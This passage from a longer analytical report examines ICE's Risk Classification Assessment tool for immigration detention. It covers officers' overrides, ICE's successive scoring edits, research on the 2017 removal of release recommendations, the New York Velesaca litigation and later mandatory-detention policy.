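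Trump and Hillary Clinton also held their first televised debate on the evening of the announcement, so officers may have reacted to the debate or to the general excitement of the campaign rather than to the endorsement. Either would still be a political effect. It also seems somewhat unlikely that the endorsement changed officers' minds about immigration, since most of them presumably knew where their union stood. The authors suggest that officers had come to use written dissent to express their politics, which would explain a short burst of objections better than a lasting change of view would.

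The formal model is weaker evidence of the spike than the daily rates. It attributes 4.6 points of the unexplained gap to the period after the announcement, with a margin of error from almost zero to about 9 points. The paper's text gives 5.99 points as the increase in the gap, but its results table gives that figure as the size of the gap itself. The table also puts dissent on low ratings at 7.4%, although the daily figures average 26%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The spike still deserves to be taken seriously, even though the exact estimate is unreliable.

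### Other explanations for the gap

"Unexplained" means only that the features in the model don't account for a difference. A punitive attitude could cause the difference, but so could any relevant factor missing from the model.

The data don't include the criminal record behind each rating, any special vulnerability, or whether the law made detention mandatory. An officer may learn in the interview that a man with a low rating has threatened his wife, or that a woman with a high rating is caring for a dying parent. If damaging facts like the first come up more often than mitigating facts like the second, careful officers will dissent more from low ratings. The missing information could also conceal punitive dissent. In a random sample of cases, Koulish and Evans found 893 people in expedited removal, of whom 93% had a low public safety rating. ICE detained all but 11 of the 893 without bond,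 as the tool would have recommended. Staff have little reason to dissent in such cases, so including them lowers the dissent rate on low ratings.

The models also omit local policy, which supervisors could follow instead of the tool. They include the identity of the office, but this does not solve the problem. If an office requires detention for certain people whom the tool rates low, its supervisors will dissent more on low ratings than on high ones. That difference falls in the unexplained part of the decomposition and counts as punitive bias, even if the supervisors are reluctantly following orders.

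The tool may also have been badly calibrated, meaning that its labels didn't match people's real risk. If 20% of the people it rated low were dangerous and 2% of those it rated high were harmless, an officer who judged everyone correctly would produce a gap of 18 points, about the size of the one under version 6.3. There is no particular reason to believe these numbers, but nobody can rule them out without a validation study. The dissent data contain no outcomes, and even if they did, the problem of selective labels would make the numbers hard to check.

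Finally, officers may agree with the tool about the risk but care more about one kind of mistake. Let p be the chance that a person will do serious harm if released, R the cost of releasing someone who does, and D the cost of detaining someone who wouldn't have. An officer who wants to keep the expected cost down should detain when

p × R > (1 − p) × D, or equivalently p > D / (R + D)

If a needless detention and a harmful release are equally bad, an officer should detain only when the chance of harm is above 50%. If a harmful release is nine times as bad, he should detain whenever the chance is above 10%. An officer whose name is on the release form may well think this way, since a crime by someone he released could end his career and a needless detention almost certainly won't. Koulish and Calvo found that officers dissented more from low public safety ratings than from low flight ratings.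 They suggest that releasing someone who commits a crime carries more social and professional risk than releasing someone who disappears.

Fear of blame may not be an alternative explanation to punitive bias. Koulish and Calvo's theory counts it as a form of bias because the officer treats a wrong release as worse than a wrong detention. The distinction may not matter to the person in detention, but it affects the remedy. If officers want to punish immigrants, the agency might have to change whom it recruits or who makes the decision. If they fear blame, it could protect those who follow the rules in good faith.

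### What fixed scoring rules can rule out

The scoring rules stayed the same within each version of the tool, so some explanations can't account for the changes in dissent. ICE didn't move the thresholds between the spring and autumn of 2016, so new thresholds can't explain why dissent rose. A constant error in the tool can't fully explain the changes either, because it would have been present both when dissent was 4% and when it was 14%. The same is true of any fact missing from the data that was equally common throughout.

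This reasoning covers only the changes. A badly calibrated tool could still produce much of the average 18.6-point gap, with politics adding to it as the election approached. A fixed tool can also become less accurate if the people it scores change. If its scoring worked tolerably for long-term residents but badly for recent arrivals, an increase in recent arrivals would lead to more justified dissent.

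The two-day spike in September 2016 is harder to explain in this way. Real risk among people with low ratings is unlikely to have risen suddenly across the country. If the spike wasn't confined to a few offices, it suggests that something other than the facts of the cases affected what staff wrote. It is probably the study's best evidence of political influence on dissent, but it shows at most that such influence existed for a few days. It doesn't help much in estimating how much of the gap in an ordinary month was due to punitiveness.

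The difference in consequences between wrongly releasing someone and wrongly detaining them could also explain the data, because it can change while the tool stays the same. A crime by someone ICE has just released will attract more attention during an election campaign that is largely about immigration. An officer who feared blame but had no wish to punish anyone might therefore become stricter as the election approached, as the data show.

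A rise in overrides may also reflect new orders rather than dissent. Koulish and Evans (2020), in *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*, studied ICE's New York office, which was still using version 6.3 when Trump became president. In February 2017 the new homeland security secretary, John Kelly, told officers to treat all immigration violations alike, regardless of criminal history. Overrides for people with low public safety ratings rose from about 15% that month to almost 40% in May. Koulish and Evans interpret the rise as officers expressing discontent with the tool. But the new instructions conflicted with the tool's recommendations, and an override would have been recorded the same way whether the officer agreed with the policy or merely obeyed it.

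The reasons staff typed might help to separate these explanations. Cohen and colleagues sorted overrides by reason for federal probation, but Koulish and Calvo count the objections without sorting them this way. Some reasons would probably be boilerplate, and few officers would admit that they wanted to punish someone. Still, it would be easy to tell a supervisor who cited office policy from one who cited a pending assault charge, and researchers could compare both with what staff wrote on the Tuesday and Wednesday after the endorsement.

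## How ICE rewrote the scoring to reduce overrides

ICE's headquarters was studying overrides years before outside researchers could. In February 2013, just after the national rollout, it prepared a briefing on how often supervisors rejected the RCA's recommendations and in what kinds of cases. It then made two major edits to the scoring. The first, in January 2014, was partly meant to reduce overrides, and the second, in February 2015, adapted the tool to new enforcement priorities. Evans and Koulish reconstructed both edits from files ICE released, including memos to field offices.

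### What the first overrides were about

The briefing gave both the tool's recommendations and the supervisors' final decisions:

| | Tool's recommendation | Supervisor's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Detain without bond | 47% | 76% |
| Detain with a bond | 33% | 15% |
| Release | 0.8% | 10% |
| Supervisor to determine | 20% | none |

The tool recommended a bond for 33 people in every 100, but only 15 got one, so supervisors must have rejected at least 18 of those recommendations. Supervisors overrode the tool in about 25 of every 100 cases, so most of the early overrides concerned whether a detained person could be released on bond, not whether to detain someone.

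The most common cause of overrides was expedited removal. Detention was mandatory in these cases, but the tool mistakenly recommended bond, so supervisors kept changing the recommendation to detention without bond. Between February and August 2013, ICE corrected the tool to recommend detention without bond automatically in these cases.

This fix probably also explains part of the fall in dissent in the year after the 2012 election. The tool stopped making the recommendation that supervisors rejected most often, so dissent would have fallen even if nobody's views had changed.

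Drunk driving was the second most common cause of overrides. In roughly 30% of cases with a DUI charge or conviction, supervisors replaced a recommended bond with detention without bond. The briefing proposed checking the tool's DUI scores against ICE policy and changing them if necessary, rather than having headquarters tell the field offices with no-bond policies for DUI to follow the tool.

### The January 2014 edit

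ICE headquarters told its field office directors about the new scoring on 6 January 2014 and introduced new versions of the tool on 11, 12 and 13 January. In a memo, it said it wanted to bring the tool closer to ICE's priorities and to the decisions staff were already making. It expected "a decrease in the number of times supervisors need to override RCA recommendations". It also planned to give more weight to criminal records, so that fewer people would get a low public safety rating.

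ICE rewrote the scoring partly by lowering the thresholds for public safety ratings. The range for a low rating changed from 0–4 points to 0–3, medium from 5–11 to 4–8, and high from 12 or more to 9 or more. Someone arrested for DUI who also had a recent conviction for driving without a licence scored 9 points before and after the change, but his rating went from medium to high.

ICE also changed the severity of many offences but kept the points for each severity level the same. Drug possession (except marijuana), prostitution and failure to register as a sex offender rose from low to moderate, which doubled the points for a recent conviction from 2 to 4. Several sexual offences involving children became high severity. Petty larceny, illegal re-entry, passing bad cheques and stolen property offences dropped from moderate to low.

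These reductions had less effect than they appear to, because ICE also lowered the threshold for a medium rating. A recent arrest for petty larceny had scored 4 points, which was a low rating. Under the new threshold 4 points would have been medium, so cutting the score to 2 only kept the rating low. Some people with older convictions did get a lower rating. For example, the total for a seven-year-old petty larceny conviction and a current traffic charge went from 5 points, which was medium, to 3, which was low.

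The changes to flight risk were more clearly lenient. Living with immediate family, spending six months at the same address and owning property now each took 3 points off the score instead of 1. Having a citizen spouse or child, or a record of military service, took off 3 points instead of 2. ICE also raised the penalty for having fled a removal order, broken a bond or breached immigration supervision, but only from 1 point to 2.

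At the same time, ICE raised the threshold for a low flight rating from −5 to −2. Under the original rules, someone who had lived with immediate family at the same address for six months, with no other factors raising or lowering the score, scored −2 and received a medium rating. Under the new rules, the same person scored −6, well within the low range.

Finally, ICE changed four of the nine cells in the recommendation table. For people with a low public safety rating and a medium flight rating, the tool now recommended release instead of leaving the decision to the supervisor. For those with a low public safety rating and a high flight rating, it left the decision to the supervisor instead of recommending detention with a bond. For those with a high public safety rating and a medium or high flight rating, it recommended detention without a bond instead of with one.

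ICE's new scoring made the tool more likely to recommend detention for people with criminal records and release for people with family ties and no record. ICE also relaxed its rules for people who had returned after a deportation. If they had a special vulnerability, such as having survived torture, and did not have a high public safety rating, the tool stopped recommending detention and left the choice to the supervisor.

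This edit was more likely an attempt to match what supervisors were doing, as the memo stated, than a concession to punitive staff, which would make its lenient half hard to explain. In early 2013, supervisors had released 10% of people, although the tool recommended release for under 1%. Many of those releases probably came from cases in which the tool made no recommendation, so they weren't all overrides, but they show that supervisors' decisions were more lenient than the original table's recommendations in at least some cases.

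### The February 2015 edit

In November 2014 President Obama announced new enforcement priorities under the slogan "felons, not families". The top tier included suspected terrorists, gang members, felons and people caught at the border. The second tier covered people with serious or repeated misdemeanours, people who had abused a visa, and people who had entered without permission after 1 January 2014. The lowest tier covered people with recent removal orders.

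ICE rewrote the RCA in February 2015 to match the priority groups. A guide for staff listed the recommendation that members of each group would typically receive. For example, it listed detention without bond for felons and suspected gang members, and release for people who fitted none of the groups.

The biggest changes were to flight risk. Entering without permission after 1 January 2014 now added 14 points, and abusing a visa added 7. ICE stopped counting past voluntary departures and most records of absconding. It also stopped giving credit for having a lawyer, a work permit or a pending application for an immigration benefit, and cut the credit for the remaining ties to 1 point each.

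The new thresholds were 1 or lower for low, 2 to 8 for medium, and 9 or higher for high. By Evans and Koulish's count, ties could subtract at most 6 points, so a recent arrival with 14 points needed all 6 to reach 8, the top of the medium range. A long-settled person with no points added or subtracted now had a low flight rating, whereas the two earlier versions would have rated that person medium.

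ICE kept the public safety thresholds it had set in 2014. It cut ordinary traffic offences to zero points, under a new severity level called "lowest". It added drug distribution and weapons offences to the special group worth 7 points, which already included DUI and domestic violence. It also raised suspected gang affiliation to 9 points, enough on its own for a high rating, after cutting it from 7 to 5 in 2014.

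The tool also stopped recommending bond for anyone. Supervisors could still set a bond, but this now counted as an override if the tool had recommended detention without bond.

### Two people under three sets of rules

This table shows the recommendation for each pair of ratings in all three versions. As before, it leaves out special vulnerabilities, final removal orders and mandatory detention.

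| Public safety / flight rating | From July 2012 | From January 2014 | From February 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low / low | Release | Release | Release |
| Low / medium | Supervisor to determine | Release | Supervisor to determine |
| Low / high | Detain, eligible for bond | Supervisor to determine | Supervisor to determine |
| Medium / low | Supervisor to determine | Supervisor to determine | Supervisor to determine |
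| Medium / medium | Supervisor to determine | Supervisor to determine | Detain without bond |
| Medium / high | Detain, eligible for bond | Detain, eligible for bond | Detain without bond |
| High / low | Detain, eligible for bond | Detain, eligible for bond | Detain without bond |
| High / medium | Detain, eligible for bond | Detain without bond | Detain without bond |
| High / high | Detain, eligible for bond | Detain without bond | Detain without bond |

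Mateo, the invented driver from the earlier example, has two recent traffic offences. Rosa, also invented, has one conviction for cocaine possession from two years ago and no current criminal charge. ICE has charged her only with being in the country unlawfully. If it had also charged her as removable for the drug conviction, her detention would have been mandatory and all three versions would have recommended holding her without bond.

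| | From July 2012 | From January 2014 | From February 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mateo's public safety score | 4 (low) | 4 (medium) | 0 (low) |
| Recommendation if his flight rating is low | Release | Supervisor to determine | Release |
| Recommendation if his flight rating is medium | Supervisor to determine | Supervisor to determine | Supervisor to determine |
| Rosa's public safety score | 2 (low) | 4 (medium) | 4 (medium) |
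| Recommendation if her flight rating is low | Release | Supervisor to determine | Supervisor to determine |
| Recommendation if her flight rating is medium | Supervisor to determine | Supervisor to determine | Detain without bond |

The 2014 edit raised Mateo's rating by moving the threshold past his score, and Rosa's by doubling the points for her offence. The 2015 edit cleared Mateo completely because his offences no longer counted. Rosa's rating stayed at medium. If her flight rating was also medium, the tool went from making no recommendation to recommending detention without bond.

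The table keeps each person's flight rating the same across versions, but ICE's edits changed flight scores too. Mateo's ties to his family and home keep his flight rating low in every version, so the tool would first recommend his release, then leave the decision to the supervisor, and then recommend his release again.

Suppose Rosa has lived for two years with her husband, a US citizen, and her file mentions past drug use. Her flight score is −3 (medium) under the original rules and −8 (low) after the 2014 edit, and it stays low in 2015. Her flight rating improves at the same time as her public safety rating gets worse, and all three versions leave the decision to the supervisor. But if she had crossed the border without permission in March 2014, the 2015 version would have rated her flight risk high and recommended detention without bond.

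### Recommendations that nobody can override

Changing a tool's recommendations can reduce overrides without changing how many people are detained. Suppose the tool recommends release for 100 people in one cell of the table, and supervisors would detain 60 of them whatever it recommended. The agency records 60 overrides, each with a written reason. If it changes the recommendation to detention, it records 40 overrides, for the people released. If it changes the cell to "supervisor to determine", it records none, because there is no recommendation to override.

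Likewise, a supervisor who detained Mateo would have had to explain the decision in 2013 and 2015, but not in 2014. Koulish and Calvo describe the RCA as a "nudge", meaning a default that leaves people free to choose but makes one choice slightly easier. The small effort of typing a justification made the nudge work, and the "supervisor to determine" recommendation removed the need for it.

It also removed information, since the written reasons might have shown headquarters whether supervisors were worried about traffic offences in general or about something specific in the file.

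ICE apparently had goals besides lowering its override rate, since it could have brought the rate to zero by putting "supervisor to determine" in all nine cells. Each of the three versions instead had exactly three such cells, though not the same three. The 2014 edit changed one of them to a release recommendation, which supervisors could then override. The 2015 edit reversed that change, possibly because supervisors had kept detaining the people the cell covered, but the only reason given in the documents is the new priorities.

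ICE could also limit supervisors' discretion in these cases. After February 2015, people who had abused a visa typically got "supervisor to determine", but a supervisor needed the field office director's approval to detain someone for visa abuse alone. ICE could have required a written reason for every detention in the other "supervisor to determine" cells as well.

### What dissent explains and what policy explains

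Supervisors' overrides explain the 2013 fix to expedited removal well, though ICE would have had a legal reason to make that change even if supervisors had never complained. For the January 2014 changes, the memo cites both ICE's priorities and supervisors' decisions, so either could have led to the greater weight on criminal records. It is unclear whether ICE would have raised the points for drug possession if supervisors had been content to release people like Rosa.

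The 2015 edit mostly followed policy. ICE took the new cutoff date, the treatment of visa abuse and the new group of serious misdemeanours from the president's priorities. The edit also made release more likely for long-settled people with minor traffic records. The administration wanted this, but it isn't clear that the staff who had opposed its enforcement policies did.

It is harder to tell whether overrides led to the change for DUI cases. Someone with a single DUI charge and a medium flight rating got no recommendation until February 2015, when the tool began to recommend detention without bond. Supervisors had been overriding the tool to choose that outcome in 2013, so ICE may have made the edit as a late concession to them. But DUI was also an enforcement priority, and ICE would probably have made the same edit if nobody had overridden a DUI recommendation.

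The decision to stop recommending bonds may also have had more than one cause. Supervisors had rejected more than half of the bond recommendations in early 2013, which could have been a reason to drop them. But many of those rejections involved expedited removal, and ICE had already fixed that problem.

Koulish and Calvo write in the same paper that changing priorities caused much of the rewriting and that officers' resistance led to frequent edits meant to lower dissent. These claims are compatible if they apply to different edits, and the documents suggest that they largely do.

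### Did wider gaps in dissent make the rules harsher?

Koulish and Calvo (2021) make the stronger claim that ICE made its scoring harsher when staff objected more to low risk ratings than to high ones. The 2014 memo is direct evidence that overrides influenced the scoring. But headquarters wrote about the number of overrides, not about which ratings staff objected to more. It could reduce that number by making the tool either stricter or more lenient, and in January 2014 it did some of each.

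There are also few edits to learn from, because most of the tool's 19 versions differed little. Researchers group them into three periods separated by two major edits. Koulish and Calvo's main estimates cover one version from before the first edit and one from after the second, and the gap was larger in the later version. The larger gap came after the harsher 2015 rules, so it can't have caused them, though the rules may have helped widen it.

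Researchers also can't compare offices where dissent changed the scoring with offices where it didn't, because every ICE office used the same version. A useful comparison would be another agency whose staff objected just as often but whose managers didn't change the tool, or one that tightened its rules although its staff were satisfied.

A more practical test would compare offences whose points changed in the 2014 edit. If overrides drove the changes, supervisors should have rejected release recommendations more often for people with drug convictions, whose points went up, than for people with petty larceny convictions, whose points went down. ICE disclosed records of about 2,500 cases with enough detail for this test. But the tool recommended release for only 0.8% of people in early 2013, and at that rate 2,500 cases would include only about 20 release recommendations. The larger file of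 1.4 million records doesn't list people's offences.

Koulish and Evans write that officers with a bias towards detention were able to "train" the algorithm. The metaphor is fair enough, but it can hide who made the decision. Administrators read the override counts and chose new numbers for the scoring, when they could have kept the old ones and accepted the overrides.

### Whether the new ratings still measured risk

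Evans and Koulish argue that the RCA began to follow detention practice instead of guiding it. ICE raised Rosa's rating because supervisors had been detaining people with criminal records, although her conviction was no more dangerous in 2014 than in 2013. The released files contained no evidence that ICE had relied on outcomes, such as new crimes by people the tool had rated low, for either this change or the original weights, and the memo did not mention any.

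A supervisor's decision to detain someone isn't evidence that the person would have done harm. Some supervisors were also following office rules, and scoring edits based on their decisions would make those rules look like evidence of danger. The best defence of the 2014 edit is that supervisors knew relevant facts that the tool didn't include. If they had good reasons for detaining most people with drug convictions, raising the points would have added that knowledge to the tool.

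Evans and Koulish object that the 2015 scoring replaced risk with enforcement priorities. They accept that dropping traffic offences brought the public safety score closer to real danger, but see no similar justification for scoring the entry date. The RCA used a fixed date rather than length of residence, which a good tool could reasonably count because recent arrivals might well have fewer ties and be more likely to disappear. Someone who crossed the border in the last week of December 2013 got no points, while someone who crossed two weeks later got 14 and would still have got 14 in October 2016, after nearly three years in the country. The RCA had also stopped counting a record of absconding, which is fairly direct evidence of flight risk.

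In 2012 guidance, ICE told staff that it had developed the RCA to support its enforcement priorities, so it could answer that it had never promised a pure measure of risk. An agency with limited resources needs some way to decide whom to pursue and arrest, but deciding whom to detain while a case is pending is a different question, because the legal justification for civil detention depends on flight risk or danger. Evans and Koulish conclude that detention recommendations based on other characteristics were unconstitutional.

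ICE could have avoided some of the confusion by showing enforcement priority as a separate item on the supervisor's screen. Instead, a supervisor reviewing a recent arrival with a settled home and no criminal record would see "high" next to flight risk. She could not tell that the rating came almost entirely from the person's arrival date unless she opened the individual factors.

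## What happened when ICE's tool stopped recommending release

On 5 June 2017 ICE changed the RCA so that it could no longer recommend release. Until then, the tool could recommend detention or release, or refer the case to a supervisor without a recommendation ("supervisor to determine"). After the change, it referred cases two-thirds less often. Hausman (2025) found in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* that it began recommending detention in more than nine cases out of ten.

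In 2015, ICE had already stopped the tool from recommending bonds, so the tool could now recommend only detention without bond. ICE also changed the flight scores. According to *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy*, a statement by the American Civil Liberties Union, the new scoring put longstanding residents in the high-risk category. That would help explain why the tool referred so few people to supervisors.

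Overrides may have prompted this edit too. Koulish and Evans argue that the change began in February 2017, when officers in New York started to reject the tool's recommendations more often, and that the June version made their practice official. The order of events fits this account, but the homeland security secretary's February instruction to treat all immigration violations alike could have caused both the overrides and the edit. Hausman describes the edit as a policy decision to detain more people.

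### Measuring the effect

A comparison of release rates in 2016 and 2018 would reveal little about the edit, because the president, the enforcement orders and the people ICE arrested all changed in between. Hausman used a regression discontinuity in time, a method that looks for a sudden jump on the date of a change. In a simple version, the analyst fits this equation to cases from before and after the date:

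Release rate = a + b × t + J × After + c × t × After

Here t is the number of days since 5 June 2017 (negative for earlier days), and After is 0 before the change and 1 from then on. The terms with b and c let the release rate follow a different trend before and after the change. J, the jump, is the difference between the rate the earlier trend predicts for 5 June and the rate at which the later trend begins. If the release rate had been falling by half a percentage point a month and then fell by five points overnight, J would measure the five-point drop but not the slow decline.

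Hausman found that the release rate, counting both outright release and release on bond, fell from about 10% of decisions to about 5%.

The method assumes that the rate would have continued smoothly through 5 June if ICE had left the tool alone. The orders of early 2017 don't threaten this assumption much, since they had been in force for months. Officers also had little chance to rush cases through before the change or delay them until after it, because ICE makes its first custody decision within 48 hours. Another change on the same day would be a bigger problem. In 2014 ICE had sent its field offices a memo about the new scoring. If it sent one in 2017 that also urged them to release fewer people, the jump would include the memo's effect.

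A short burst of unusual decisions could also distort the method's results. The spike in dissent after the officers' union endorsed Trump in 2016 lasted about two days, and an analyst who looked only at those days might have mistaken it for a lasting change. Still, it is unlikely that releases halved for some other reason just as the software changed. The result is good evidence that a scoring edit can change ICE's decisions as well as the tool's recommendations.

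### Where the lost releases came from

Staff had been rejecting well over half of the tool's release recommendations, so removing those recommendations may not have cost many releases by itself. The fall in referrals could have mattered more. This table uses invented numbers that roughly fit the rates Hausman reports:

| | Cases before | Released before | Cases after | Released after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
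| Tool recommends release | 30 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Tool refers to supervisor | 270 | 81 | 90 | 27 |
| Tool recommends detention | 700 | 7 | 910 | 23 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 50 |

In this example, supervisors release 30% of the people referred to them both before and after the change. The loss of release recommendations leads to 12 fewer releases, and the fall in referrals leads to 54 fewer. Staff offset 16 of these lost releases by overriding detention recommendations slightly more often (2.5% of the time instead of 1%). The real proportions could be quite different. Hausman says he cannot separate the effect of the new flight scores from that of the new recommendations.

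The overall override rate also falls in the example, from 25 of 730 recommendations (3.4%) to 23 of 910 (2.5%), even though the number of releases halves.

### Two override rates in one workforce

Before the edit, staff overrode well over half of release recommendations and almost no detention recommendations. Hausman knows of no other setting in which judges almost never override a tool's recommendation to detain. ICE's overall figures did not show this difference. Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention* cites a 2015 government review, which found that officers overrode nearly 22% of decisions in the tool's first year and 7.6% after the 2014 edit.

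Hausman's rates look very different from those of Koulish and Calvo, who found dissent under version 6.3 in 20.3% of cases with a low public safety rating and 1.7% of cases with a high one. One reason may be that the studies counted different people's decisions. Hausman looks at both officers' decisions and supervisors' responses, but it is unclear whether Koulish and Calvo measured dissent by officers or by supervisors.

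The larger reason is probably that the studies use different denominators. Koulish and Calvo divide by everyone with a given public safety rating, whatever the tool recommended. Hausman divides by the people for whom the tool recommended release, or by those for whom it recommended detention. Suppose 1,000 people have a low public safety rating. At most about 230 of them would also have the low flight rating needed for a release recommendation. If staff rejected 60% of those recommendations, they would make 138 overrides, about 14% of the 1,000. The rest of the 20.3% would have to come from other disagreements, such as staff rejecting recommendations to detain.

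Grouping overrides by the tool's recommendation also shows the direction of each one, which Koulish and Calvo had to assume. Staff who overrode a recommendation to release imposed more restriction, and staff rarely overrode a recommendation to detain in order to impose less. This supports their view that dissent mostly favoured detention, though fear of blame or strict local policies could have produced the same pattern.

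Releases fell by half after the 2017 edit, so the tool's output must have affected the outcome for some people, unless something else changed that day. The two rates alone don't show this influence, because staff who had decided to detain nearly everyone would reject most release recommendations and accept nearly all detention recommendations even if they ignored the tool.

Effort may be part of the explanation, because after the edit officers more often had to type a justification for going against the tool when they released someone. Hausman points to a similar effect in the New York City police, where Mummolo found that officers stopped fewer people once they had to document their stops more fully. The searches they still made were more likely to find contraband.

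After June 2017, officers disagreed with detention recommendations slightly more often, but supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who chose release. Hausman suggests that ICE staff followed detention recommendations so closely because they lack a judge's independence.

The edit therefore let ICE adopt a policy of detaining more people without announcing it. Headquarters did not have to order anyone to do so, and a supervisor still signed each decision. Hausman says agencies should perhaps make such changes as openly as other policy changes. Changes in law enforcement priorities usually come with a memo or a speech, which people can argue with more easily than an unpublished scoring table.

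### The New York office in court

In February 2020 the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) and The Bronx Defenders, a public defence organisation, sued ICE over detention decisions in its New York field office. They alleged that since mid-2017 the office had followed an unwritten "No-Release Policy" and detained without bond almost everyone it arrested. Their evidence came from records the NYCLU had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Hausman, then a doctoral student, analysed them for the plaintiffs.

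The federal judge, Alvin Hellerstein, in *Velesaca v. Wolf* (later *Velesaca v. Decker*), reproduced Hausman's counts:

| New York field office | January 2013 to 5 June 2017 | 6 June 2017 to September 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone: released without bond | 2,227 of 13,532 (16%) | 109 of 6,788 (under 2%) |
| Everyone: bond set | 1,719 (13%) | 4 of 6,901 (under 0.1%) |
| Low on both risk scales: released without bond | 348 of 874 (40%) | 9 of 322 (3%) |
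| Low on both risk scales: bond set | 61 (7%) | 3 of 322 (1%) |
| Low on both risk scales: detained without bond | 465 (53%) | 310 of 322 (96%) |

Even before June 2017, the office detained more than half of the people rated low on both scales, although the RCA's table called for their release unless the law required detention. After the change, ICE detained nearly everyone who still received these ratings.

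The release rate fell much more steeply in New York than nationally. Every field office used the same tool, so the edit can't explain all of New York's decline, which also began before the edit. According to Hellerstein, the office released around 40% of the people it arrested in 2013 and 2014, including those released on bond, well above its average for the whole period before the edit. The plaintiffs alleged that the office had adopted its own blanket policy at about the same time as the software changed.

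ICE denied having such a policy. William Joyce, a deputy director of the New York office, swore that officers considered each person individually. He said that 2,108 of the 2,477 people the office arrested in the 2019 fiscal year had a criminal conviction or pending charges, and that more people across the country were missing their hearings after release. Both facts are relevant, but Hellerstein noted that ICE did not claim either had changed sharply around 2017. The records before him showed rising arrests of people without a criminal background, which should have led to more releases if officers were judging risk as before.

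ICE's lawyers also pointed to the human role in the process, arguing that supervisors made the final decision after using the tool, that the tool was leaving more cases to supervisors, and that staff were departing from its recommendations more often. Hausman's later national results show that such referrals fell sharply in June 2017, though they could have risen at other times. Hellerstein replied that none of these arguments explained why refusals of release had "skyrocketed". His reasoning is persuasive. If supervisors could override the tool but released fewer than 2% of people, their power to override was poor evidence that they were judging each case individually.

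The plaintiffs also said that immigration judges granted bond to about 40% of the people who reached a substantive bond hearing. This suggests that ICE was detaining many people whom a judge would have released. The figure isn't an exact measure of ICE's mistakes, because people with stronger cases may be more likely to pursue a hearing, and judges may hear evidence that the arresting officer didn't have.

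Hellerstein ruled for the plaintiffs on 31 March 2020 and published his reasons in May. He wrote that ICE "cannot credibly dispute that which its own data strongly shows". He held that a court can infer an unwritten policy from the pattern of decisions. An agency may change its policy, but it must explain the change. His preliminary injunction barred the New York office from applying stricter release practices than it had used before 6 June 2017, but it did not cover people who had already had a bond hearing. He rejected a separate claim about disability for lack of evidence.

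### After the injunction

The plaintiffs returned to court later in 2020, saying an ICE official had revealed that the agency was still using the altered tool despite the injunction. The two sides settled in March 2022. According to The Bronx Defenders' *Settlement Secures Right to Consideration of Release for People Arrested by ICE* (2022), the settlement required ICE's New York office to consider release in every case, take account of vulnerabilities such as disability, and consider what a person could afford when setting a bond. Officers had to document their assessments and undergo training, and the plaintiffs' lawyers would receive regular data. Documented's *Settlement Forces ICE to Justify Detaining Immigrants with Disabilities* (2022) reported that ICE still disputed the allegations and said it had never had a no-release policy.

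Releases remained rare after the settlement. According to Newsday, Hellerstein found in 2025 that the office had released 0.8% of people and set a bond for another 0.4% between March 2022 and February 2025. He concluded that its practices had not changed "in any measurable way". Nearly all of that period fell under President Biden, so the low release rate continued after the administration that removed the release recommendation had left office.

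Hellerstein ordered ICE to develop a compliance plan with the plaintiffs' lawyers. He also extended the monitoring by a day for every day that ICE failed to comply, according to The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*. The lawyers could show that ICE was breaking the agreement because the settlement gave them regular figures on outcomes. Records of whether officers completed the required forms would have been much less useful, since an officer can fill in a form for each person and still detain them all.

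### What the 2025 detention policy leaves to the tool

It is unclear whether ICE still uses the RCA. The Bronx Defenders wrote in 2022 that ICE offices used it nationwide, and *Automating Deportation* (2024), a report by the Latino advocacy organisation Mijente, listed it among the tools ICE was using. Neither source shows whether ICE was still using it in 2026, or which recommendations it could make by then. The recent New York figures don't show this either, because they cover outcomes, which ICE could have reached with or without the tool.

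In any case, a change in detention policy has left much less room for risk scores to affect who is detained. The ACLU's *Maldonado Bautista Practice Advisory Update* (2026) explains that for decades the government generally treated detention as discretionary for people who had entered without permission and were arrested inside the country, so they could ask an immigration judge for bond.

On 8 July 2025, ICE adopted a new reading of the law in an internal memo. According to the American Immigration Lawyers Association's brief *ICE's New Plan to Detain Undocumented People Would Deprive Millions of Liberty* (2025), this reading makes detention mandatory for nearly everyone who entered without legal admission, no matter how long ago. ICE can still release these people on parole, a temporary permission that it grants case by case. Congress also widened mandatory detention in 2025 by passing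 the Laken Riley Act.

Mateo, the invented driver who entered without permission in 2004, would now face mandatory detention. Under the versions of the RCA whose rules are public, his low ratings and family ties would no longer affect the recommendation. The memo would make detention mandatory for Jose Velesaca, one of the two men who brought the New York case, because he had entered unlawfully. It would leave detention discretionary for the other, Abraham Uzategui, because he had entered on a visitor's visa and overstayed.

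ICE could have applied the memo by adding these people to the RCA's mandatory list, by telling supervisors to override the tool, or by not running the tool for them. Each choice would have left a very different record. If ICE had changed the list, staff would have appeared to comply with the tool in almost every case. If it had told supervisors to override, the records would have shown a surge in disagreement with the tool, though officers' opinions might not have changed.

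Most appeals courts that have considered the new policy have found it unlawful, but the 5th and 8th circuits have upheld the government's reading, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court grants review of Trump administration's mandatory detention policy for immigrants* (2026). A person's right to a bond hearing can therefore depend on where ICE is holding them. On 1 October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case of Ricardo Aparecido Barbosa da Cunha, who is from Brazil and had been in the United States for about twenty years when agents arrested him in September 2025. His lawyers say he has never faced criminal charges.

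*US Supreme Court to review indefinite immigrant detention* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that a ruling is due by the end of June 2027 and that 66,000 people were in immigration detention in July 2026. If the government loses, ICE will again have to decide whether to hold people like Barbosa da Cunha, and the RCA's recommendations could matter again if ICE still uses them. Even then, ICE might release few people. Its New York office had discretion over many of the people it arrested between 2017 and 2025, and it released almost none of them.

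### The Hurricane Score

ICE uses a different tool, the Hurricane Score, for people in its Intensive Supervision Appearance Program, which monitors people outside detention through case management and tracking technology. Mijente describes the RCA and the Hurricane Score together as tools that determine release or the terms of electronic monitoring, but the government's description of the Hurricane Score covers only people already in the programme.

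That description appears in the Department of Homeland Security's *AI Use Case Inventory* for 2025. ICE built the model and has used it since February 2019. During a periodic review, an officer or analyst enters details about a person's case and conduct, and the model produces a score from 1 to 5. A higher score means a higher estimated risk that the person will abscond. Officers may consider the score, among other things, when they decide whether to tighten or relax supervision.

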